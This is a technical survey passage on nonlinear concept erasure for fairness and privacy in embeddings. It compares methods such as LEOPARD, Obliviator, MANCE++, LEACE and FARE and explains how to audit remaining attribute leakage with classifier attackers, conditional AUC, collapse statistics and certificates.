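LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, uses MMD to choose which directions to keep. It replaces h with UUᵀh, where U has r columns, and minimises

γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD².

The first term keeps the columns at unit length and at right angles, so the result is close to an orthogonal projection, and a final step makes it exact. The projection deletes some directions and leaves distances along the others unchanged, so it cannot shrink everyone toward a point as long as the remaining directions contain some variation. The objective could still favour directions in which people hardly differ, because MMD is small there if σ is fixed. LEOPARD instead sets σ from the average distance in the data and combines five kernels, with widths from σ/8 to 2σ.

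An MMD of zero implies equal means in principle, but LEOPARD left strong linear traces of the protected attribute unless LEACE had removed them first. Combining the two methods also kept more dimensions at the same level of protection.

The largest test used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies covering 28 professions. BERT encoded each biography as a vector of 768 numbers, and neural networks then predicted gender and profession from the edited vectors. FaRM and KRaM are earlier non-linear methods that hide an attribute by spreading out the embeddings within each group.

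| Representation | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD alone, 10 dimensions | 58.8% | 53.4% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Always guessing the largest group | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Going from 150 dimensions to 50 lowered gender accuracy by less than two points but profession accuracy by more than 11, so stopping at 150 looks like the better choice for fairness. For privacy, the remaining leakage may still matter, and other kinds of attackers might find more, since these were all neural networks.

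LEOPARD was less effective at removing race from representations of tweets. With only 15 of DeepMoji's 300 dimensions left, attackers still predicted race with 57.2% accuracy, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM reduced race accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. A projection can delete only whole directions, so it must discard a lot when traces of the attribute depend on combinations of many numbers.

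### Removing the attribute in steps

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, uses a neural network as the encoder, which can bend the representation as well as project it. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). This compares two matrices of similarities, K for people's representations and L for their attributes. If C is the matrix that subtracts averages and n is the number of people, the estimate is

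HSIC = trace(KCLC) / n².

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is large when people with similar representations tend to have the same attribute. With suitable kernels and unlimited data, it is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. For two groups coded z = 0 and z = 1, with the product zz′ as the kernel for the attribute, HSIC equals p²(1 − p)² × MMD², where p is the share of one group. So HSIC, like MMD, can miss differences between the groups when the representations are much closer together than the kernel width.

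Obliviator counters this by rewarding dependence on things worth keeping. At each step, the encoder produces h′ by minimising

HSIC(h′, z) − τ₁ HSIC(h′, original) − τ₂ HSIC(h′, previous step) − τ₃ HSIC(h′, y).

A constant representation scores zero on every term. One that hides the attribute and keeps other information scores below zero, so minimizing the objective favors it over the constant one. The last term requires labels for the main task, but Obliviator can run without this term when there are no labels.

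Between steps, the method searches for functions of h′ that are strongly related to the information worth keeping and have zero covariance with the attribute's kernel features. The outputs of the best functions become the next encoder's input, so useful information is more prominent before the next round of removal.

Akbari and colleagues measured attackers' accuracy and task accuracy after every step, which gave them a curve of how much task accuracy was lost as the removal progressed. They reported the best of several non-linear attackers. On biographies and tweets represented by BERT, Obliviator lowered that attacker's accuracy to near the majority baseline, while the best competing methods left it 8 to 14 points above the baseline. At every level of attacker accuracy, Obliviator kept more task accuracy than its competitors.

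Task labels helped most when information about the task made up a small part of the representation. When labels were available, removal only slightly worsened predictions of whether a tweet mentioned another user, but the loss was noticeably larger without them. For predicting which of 28 professions a biography described, the labels mattered less at first, probably because profession accounts for much of what a biography's representation contains. They mattered more late in the removal, when the remaining gender information was harder to separate from profession.

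How much profession accuracy fell when gender was removed also depended on the original encoder. The loss was similar for BERT and GPT-2. For DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, removal that used task labels could run to completion with only a mild loss. Akbari and colleagues suggest that more capable models keep gender and profession better separated.

### Staying close to natural embeddings

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, take a different approach to preserving unknown information. They assume that representations of real inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. Edits that leave this surface are likely to damage other information. Their method repeats these steps:

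1. A neural network learns to predict the attribute from the current representations. The method retrains it every eight rounds, because each edit can expose traces that the old network missed.
2. For each representation h, the method finds the nearest unedited representations and the directions in which they vary most.
3. It takes the gradient of the network's prediction and keeps only the part along those directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation. Let u be the resulting direction, with length 1.
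4. It replaces h with h − λ(h·u)u. The step can be no longer than a fixed fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.

The limit on step length depends on how crowded each region is. It applies to each round separately, so many rounds could still move a representation far. But the method always takes its directions from the unedited data, so the edited points can't define a new, shrunken surface.

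The formula in step 4 does not contain the person's own z. Training the networks requires labels, but anyone with the trained networks could edit a new person's representation without knowing that person's attribute. By the data-processing inequality, such an edit cannot add information about the attribute.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then deletes two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most. This addresses differences in mean and spread before the search for subtler traces, without using the separate map for each class that made QLEACE backfire. Avitan and colleagues tested their methods in 119 settings, including 13 language models and 40 attributes of celebrity photographs. MANCE++ hid the chosen attributes better than Obliviator under the same limits on lost accuracy for other attributes. It also preserves the number of dimensions, which Obliviator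 can change, so an edited vector can go straight back into the model that produced the original.

A removal objective could also guard against collapse by penalizing errors in reconstructing the original representation, because a constant representation allows no better reconstruction than the average. Edwards and Storkey used a similar optional penalty in adversarial training.

### How the methods compare

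The guarantees in the table are mathematical. Those that depend on a measure being zero hold for the true distributions, which a finite sample can only approximate.

| Method | Guarantee | Needs a new person's attribute? | What resists collapse | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution loss with ranking penalty | Independence if MMD is zero | Yes | Penalty for changed recommendations | NDCG down 1.9% |
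| LEGO | No general limit on leakage | Yes | Limit on total movement | NDCG down 3.4% |
| LEACE | No linear predictor beats a constant guess | No | Smallest possible change | Profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% |
| Kernel removal | None against other kernels | No | Matching the cleaned features | Profession accuracy from 76.9% to 74.2% |
| LEACE and LEOPARD | Independence if MMD is zero | No | Orthogonal projection | Profession accuracy from 80.0% to 65.5% or 54.1% |
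| Obliviator | Independence if HSIC is zero | No | Reward for keeping other information | Mild with DeepSeek and task labels, larger with BERT |
| MANCE++ | None against all attackers | No | Short steps along natural directions | Less leakage than Obliviator at equal limits on damage |

Methods that need to know everyone's attribute may be acceptable for a recommender with a fixed table of users, but they usually aren't for an encoder that processes new texts or photographs. They can also add information about the attribute if they fail to match the groups' distributions.

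### When some loss is unavoidable

The earlier limit on accuracy for tweets with an 80/20 split between men and women is a case of a general rule. Let D be the smallest share of one group whose labels would have to change to give both groups the same mix of labels, and let q be the smaller group's share of the population. A classifier that uses a representation independent of the attribute must give both groups the same mix of predictions. Its error rate is therefore at least

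q × D.

For those tweets, q is 0.5 and D is 0.6, which gives the 70% limit again. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* credits Zhao and Gordon (2022) with demonstrating this trade-off.

The same reasoning shows how much of the accuracy lost with LEOPARD on the biographies was avoidable. The paper also reports that a profession classifier trained on the original representations had an accuracy of 79.5%. The absolute differences between the shares of men and women it assigned to each profession add up to 0.57. Making the two distributions equal would require changing the predictions for half that share, 28.5%, of one gender. The smaller gender makes up 46.5% of the people, so changing only its predictions would affect 13.3% of all predictions.

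Even if every changed prediction had been correct, accuracy would still be about 66%. The adjusted predictions would contain no information about gender, so they could serve as a representation on their own. LEOPARD's 50-dimensional version reached only 54.1% accuracy and still leaked a little information about gender. At least 12 points of its loss therefore came from the method rather than from the link between gender and profession. The comparison favors the adjusted predictions, because making them requires knowing the task and each person's gender in advance, while LEOPARD had to preserve information for tasks nobody had specified.

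Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off they observed with DeepSeek reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a link in the real world. That is right for the part of the loss that better representations can avoid, but it cannot explain all of the loss when the attribute and the label are correlated, because the limit above applies to every encoder.

The team also found that the trade-off grew worse when they made race and sentiment more strongly correlated in the training tweets. They attribute this to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the true dependence. This bias matters if the removal is meant for a balanced population. In the skewed population, the correlation would force a loss even with a perfect estimate.

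When the attribute and label are independent, hiding the attribute need not reduce accuracy. In the balanced tweets, each race wrote equal numbers of positive and negative tweets, so hiding race did not in itself require the 5.6-point drop in sentiment accuracy under LEOPARD. FaRM hid race better, and its accuracy fell by only 1.9 points.

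## How can one tell whether an attribute has really been removed?

An attacker that scores at chance may have failed because the attribute is gone. It may also have failed because it was the wrong kind of classifier, because its training went badly, or because the test itself was unsuitable. A good testing procedure gives those other explanations as little room as possible:

1. Fit the removal, train the attackers and run the final test on three separate sets of people.
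2. Standardise the embeddings before the attack, since very small inputs can defeat a neural network on their own.
3. Train new attackers from several families: linear, neural network, kernel, decision tree and nearest neighbour.
4. Run every attacker on the original embeddings as well as the edited ones.
5. Pick the strongest attacker on validation data and report its score on the test people.
6. Treat an AUC clearly below 0.5 as possible leakage.
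7. Repeat the attack among people who share the same task label.
8. Measure how widely each group is still spread and how well the embeddings still serve the task.

### Whom to test on

LEACE holds any fitted linear attacker to an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the removal, so that score is no evidence about anyone else. For new people, a gap between the group means returns, because the removal deleted a difference estimated from a sample. He and colleagues estimate the gap's size. If the embeddings are rescaled so that each group varies by about 1 in every direction, the squared gap is roughly

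(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p)),

where d is the length of the embedding, n the number of people in the fitting data and p the share of one group. For Gaussian groups, an attacker who knew the gap's direction would reach an AUC of Φ(√((d − 1) / (2n p(1 − p)))), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function.

The celebrity photographs had 768-number embeddings, and the fitting data contained about 93,000 images. For an attribute that half the people have, the formula gives 0.55, close to the 0.54 to 0.55 that linear attackers averaged. For the chest X-rays, with about 11,000 images and a tube in 7% of them, it gives 0.76. Real attackers should do worse because they have to estimate the direction from their own data.

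He and colleagues also kept all images of each person on the same side of every split. Otherwise an attacker could match a person to their training images and reuse the attribute label.

The test users should be split differently for a recommender that stores user embeddings in a lookup table. Removal edits every stored user's embedding, and an outsider would see exactly those edited embeddings. The test should therefore apply removal to all users and hold some out only from the attackers' training.

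### Which attackers to use

Testing only with linear classifiers can be badly misleading, because a nonlinear classifier may still recover the attribute. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) tried to predict gender associations from GloVe word vectors after null-space projection. A linear classifier was right 55.0% of the time, and a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel was right 94.4% of the time. Their method, which repeatedly moves each vector to the decision boundary of a newly trained neural network, lowered the SVM's accuracy to 69.9%, still well above chance. The linear classifier's accuracy was 56.6%.

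Non-linear attackers disagree among themselves too. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* compares three families on the same edited embeddings:

| Attacker | Gender from biographies | Race from mention tweets | Race from sentiment tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Gaussian SVM | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |
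| Majority baseline | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |

Nearest neighbours, the simplest of the three methods, found the most leakage in two of the three cases. On the mention tweets, testing with the network alone would have missed more than half of the leakage.

Akbari and colleagues used the same ten classifiers to attack every method in their comparison, and for each method they reported the highest accuracy any classifier reached. Three were copies of a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained from different random starts. The other seven were Gaussian SVMs that differed in how quickly similarity falls with distance and how heavily they penalise mistakes on the training data. When similarity falls quickly and the penalty is heavy, an SVM can draw a boundary around small clusters, so it tests whether the groups really overlap. They also tried a network with five hidden layers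 and random forests of 100 trees, but these found less leakage than the original ten.

In the case described earlier, where the networks scored at chance on an edited representation but an SVM scored above it, the successful SVM was the one with the narrowest kernel and the heaviest penalty. Reducing the number of dimensions let the hard-to-train networks match the SVM's accuracy, and Akbari and colleagues found that this often made attackers more accurate. A test should therefore attack both the original embeddings and a lower-dimensional version of them.

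Akbari and colleagues also measured accuracy on the attacker's training data. A flexible network can usually memorise its training examples, so a failure to do so suggests that the groups overlap. The training accuracy of their five-layer network fell almost to chance by the end of the removal. The test requires a sensible choice of network, since a large enough one can memorise almost anything in a high-dimensional space. It also requires standardised inputs, because collapsed embeddings could otherwise pass the test.

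### Reading the scores

Reporting the best of many attackers on the test data exaggerates leakage when the test set is small. If ten independent attackers each guess the gender of 110 people at random, the best will be right about 57% of the time on average. He et al. avoid this by choosing between attackers on validation data. They also measure the noise by shuffling the attribute in the attackers' training data, repeating the attack several times and taking the 97.5th percentile of the scores. They count only an AUC above that level, 0.523 for the photographs and 0.578 for the X-rays, as leakage.

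A score well below chance can also mean that the attribute is still recoverable, because reversing the classifier's answers would put it above chance. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022), three kinds of SVM were trained to predict the gender associations of words after a kernel-based removal. Two had an accuracy of 50.2%, and the one with a polynomial kernel had 44.5%. Shao and colleagues count all three as successful removals. But reversing the third classifier's answers would have given 55.5%, and the test set had about 4,500 words, half from each group, so chance would typically shift accuracy by less than one percentage point. The choice to reverse should be based on validation data, because choosing the better direction on the test data would make noise look like leakage.

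A test should assume that the attacker knows the removal formula. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports an experiment on removing information about whether a prompt was toxic from a language model's internal states. After an edit that matched means and covariances, attackers identified the attribute correctly 71.3% of the time. When they inverted the edit first, their accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% they reached on unedited states.

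### Hidden overall but readable within a subgroup

The earlier coin-flip example showed that an attribute can be undetectable from the representation alone but detectable by someone who also knows the task label. The same can happen when the attribute and the label are correlated. Suppose a hospital releases one number per patient, either low or high. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the protected attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube.

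| Patients | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | 3 | 5 |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 0 | 2 |
| Healthy lung, tube | 2 | 0 |
| Healthy lung, no tube | 5 | 3 |

Five of the ten patients with a tube have a low number and five have a high one, and the same is true of the ten patients without a tube. The number alone therefore gives no information about whether a patient has a tube. But every patient with a collapsed lung and a low number has a tube, and no patient with a healthy lung and a high number has one.

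He and colleagues measure this conditional leakage with a conditional AUC. They compute an attacker's AUC separately for each task label, then average the results, weighting each label by the number of ways to pair a person in it who has the attribute with one who doesn't. In the example, the ordinary AUC is 0.5 and the conditional AUC is 0.69.

More thorough removal would not solve the problem, because the conflict that He and colleagues prove for linear guardedness also holds for full independence. If the attribute and the label are correlated, a representation independent of the attribute must either carry no information about the label or leak the attribute among people with the same label. If the recipients are entitled to learn the diagnosis, they are also entitled to whatever it implies about the tube, so the leakage that matters is what the embedding reveals about the tube beyond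 that.

The medical experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Of these, 3,196 showed a collapsed lung, 1,423 showed a chest tube, and 1,253 showed both. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886. The attackers were logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers, both with standardised inputs. For the conditional test, both attackers also received the diagnosis.

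The table shows results for RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. TC-LEACE is He and colleagues' variant of LEACE, which equalises the group means within each diagnosis instead of overall. It applies one formula to every image and does not require a new patient's diagnosis.

| AUC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, overall | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnoses | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
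| Tube, within diagnoses, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, attackers could still tell who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, even though LEACE would have passed two common checks. A linear attacker scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, and the overall attack scored 0.804, worse than predicting from the diagnosis alone. TC-LEACE would also look leakier than LEACE in an overall test, although the two leak about equally within diagnoses and TC-LEACE preserves far more of the linear signal for the task.

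Another method, a form of the confound regression described earlier, made conditional leakage worse. Across three encoders, the network's conditional AUC rose from 0.80–0.88 on the original embeddings to 0.88–0.95. Most patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, so subtracting the overall difference between the groups moves patients with a tube toward the healthy ones. Among patients with the same diagnosis, that shift distinguishes those with a tube from those without.

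The X-ray results come from a single pair of attributes, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. The validation sets had between one and nine such images, so He et al. had to choose between the conditional attackers by overall AUC, and sometimes chose the weaker one. With the BiomedCLIP encoder, the chosen attackers had a conditional AUC of 0.648 after LEACE, while the network alone reached 0.731.

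A broader test used the 85 pairs of attributes in the celebrity photographs, with one attribute in each pair, such as smiling, as the task and the other, such as high cheekbones, as the protected attribute. After LEACE, the conditional AUC averaged 0.86 to 0.90, and 92% to 97% of the original conditional leakage remained. Most of the pairs were weakly correlated, so overall and conditional scores differed by 0.003 on average. The gap grew with the correlation, so the conditional test matters most when the attribute and the task are strongly correlated.

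### Cheap checks for collapse

Attacks take time and can fail for unrelated reasons, but a few summary statistics take seconds to compute and can expose a collapse directly.

- **Spread of each group:** the average squared distance from the group's mean, divided by its value before the removal. Values near zero mean that the group has collapsed.
- **Variance ratio:** one group's spread after the removal divided by the other's. A value far from 1 means that distance from the centre reveals the attribute.
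- **Effective rank:** exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction. It is 16 if 16 directions vary equally and 1 if all the variation lies along a line.
- **Movement:** the average squared change in the embeddings, divided by their original total variance. Moving everyone to the mean gives exactly 1.
- **Task accuracy:** the accuracy of both the existing task classifier and one refitted on the edited embeddings.

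The last check also protects against mistaking a damaged representation for a fair one. Shao and colleagues applied null-space projection to tweets using only 5,000 examples labelled with race. The gap between the races in the share of positive tweets correctly recognised fell from 0.14 to 0.02, but sentiment accuracy also fell, from 76% to 57%. They point out that it is hard to tell whether the method closed the gap by removing the bias or by corrupting the representation.

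Suppose a recommender has twice as many men as women, and each user's embedding has 16 independent Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of 1. A pairwise removal then leaves both groups with the same mean but reduces the standard deviation to 0.001 for women and 0.002 for men. An auditor tests equal numbers of each:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Difference between group means | 0 |
| AUC of a fitted linear attacker | 0.50 |
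| AUC of a heavily regularised network, inputs not standardised | 0.50 |
| Effective rank | 16, as before |
| Movement | 0.997 |
| Ratio of men's variance to women's | 4 |

The embeddings still reveal gender, although the first four results look reassuring. The network fails to predict gender because the embeddings lie within about 0.006 of the centre on average, below the 0.01 at which the penalty used in the recommender experiments makes a constant prediction optimal. Effective rank does not detect the collapse because the embeddings have shrunk equally in every direction. The movement score shows that almost nothing of the original embeddings remains, and the variance ratio reveals the leak. The best rule based on squared distance from the centre misclassifies 2.0% of women and 3.5% of men, and its AUC is 0.996.

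A variance ratio of 1 would not have shown that the attribute had been removed, because the women's representations might vary mostly in one direction and the men's in another, with the same total variance. Comparing the groups' full covariance matrices would detect this, but not differences in shape between distributions with the same covariance.

### Why failed attacks are not proof

No number of failed attackers proves that an attribute is gone, since the next one may use a pattern that the others missed.

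The amount of data also limits what a test can detect. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* supplements its attackers with a permutation test, which needs no classifier. The test uses HSIC to measure the dependence between embeddings and race, then repeats the measurement after each of 500 shuffles of the race labels. It rejects independence if the real labels give a higher value than about 95% of the shuffled ones. The table shows how often the test rejected independence in 20 separate samples of tweets after removal.

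| People per sample | Mention tweets | Sentiment tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If race and the embeddings were independent, about one sample in 20 would fail whatever the sample size. An auditor with 1,000 people would have found nothing, while one with 5,000 would usually have detected the remaining dependence in the mention tweets. On the unedited embeddings, all 20 samples failed even with 1,000 people, so the removal had reduced the dependence but not eliminated it.

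### What a certificate adds

A certificate is an upper limit on how accurately any attacker can predict the attribute, including attackers that nobody has tried. Balunović and colleagues calculate such a limit for fair normalizing flows, but it is only as reliable as their estimate of how the original data is distributed.

*FARE* (2022) avoids the need for such an estimate by restricting the encoder to a limited number of possible outputs, or cells. Everyone in the same cell gets the same representation, so an attacker can do no more than learn which group is more common in each cell. If a_c and b_c are the shares of the two groups in cell c and the groups are equally common, the best possible accuracy is

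½ + ¼ Σ |a_c − b_c|.

Suppose there are four cells, containing 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of women and 25%, 30%, 25% and 20% of men. The best attacker is then right 52.5% of the time. These shares come from a sample, so a certificate must add a margin for error. With 10,000 people sampled from each group, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to every combination of cells) gives a limit of 54.3% with 95% confidence. With 100,000 from each, the limit falls to 53.1%. *FARE* uses its own bound, but sample size has the same effect. Its certificates were tighter on income data for the whole United States than on data for California alone.

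The classifiers trained on *FARE*'s representations all stayed below the certified limit on unfairness. Merging people into cells discards some information, which lowered the best accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points compared with training without a fairness constraint.

The guarantee holds only if the people in the sample are independent draws from the population the encoder will serve, their attribute labels are correct, and the sample is separate from the data that determined the cells. The attacker must also see only the cell. Counting cannot certify an ordinary embedding of 16 or 768 continuous numbers, because almost everyone has a cell of their own.

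*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a different kind of guarantee. It trains an encoder to hide the attribute and a decoder to rebuild the original embedding from the edited one plus the attribute. If the rebuilding is perfect and the edited embedding is independent of the attribute, the removal is complete and has discarded nothing else. The proof assumes that the remaining information is independent of the attribute. One can measure the rebuilding error, but independence is what the attackers and the permutation test were meant to test, so the theorem does not certify any particular set of embeddings.

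None of these guarantees covers conditional leakage, because they assume the attacker does not know the task label. *FARE*'s method could count the cells separately for each label, but small subgroups would make the limit loose. For example, the X-ray collection has only 170 images with a tube and no collapsed lung. With four cells, the margin for sampling error in that subgroup alone would add about seven percentage points to the certified accuracy.
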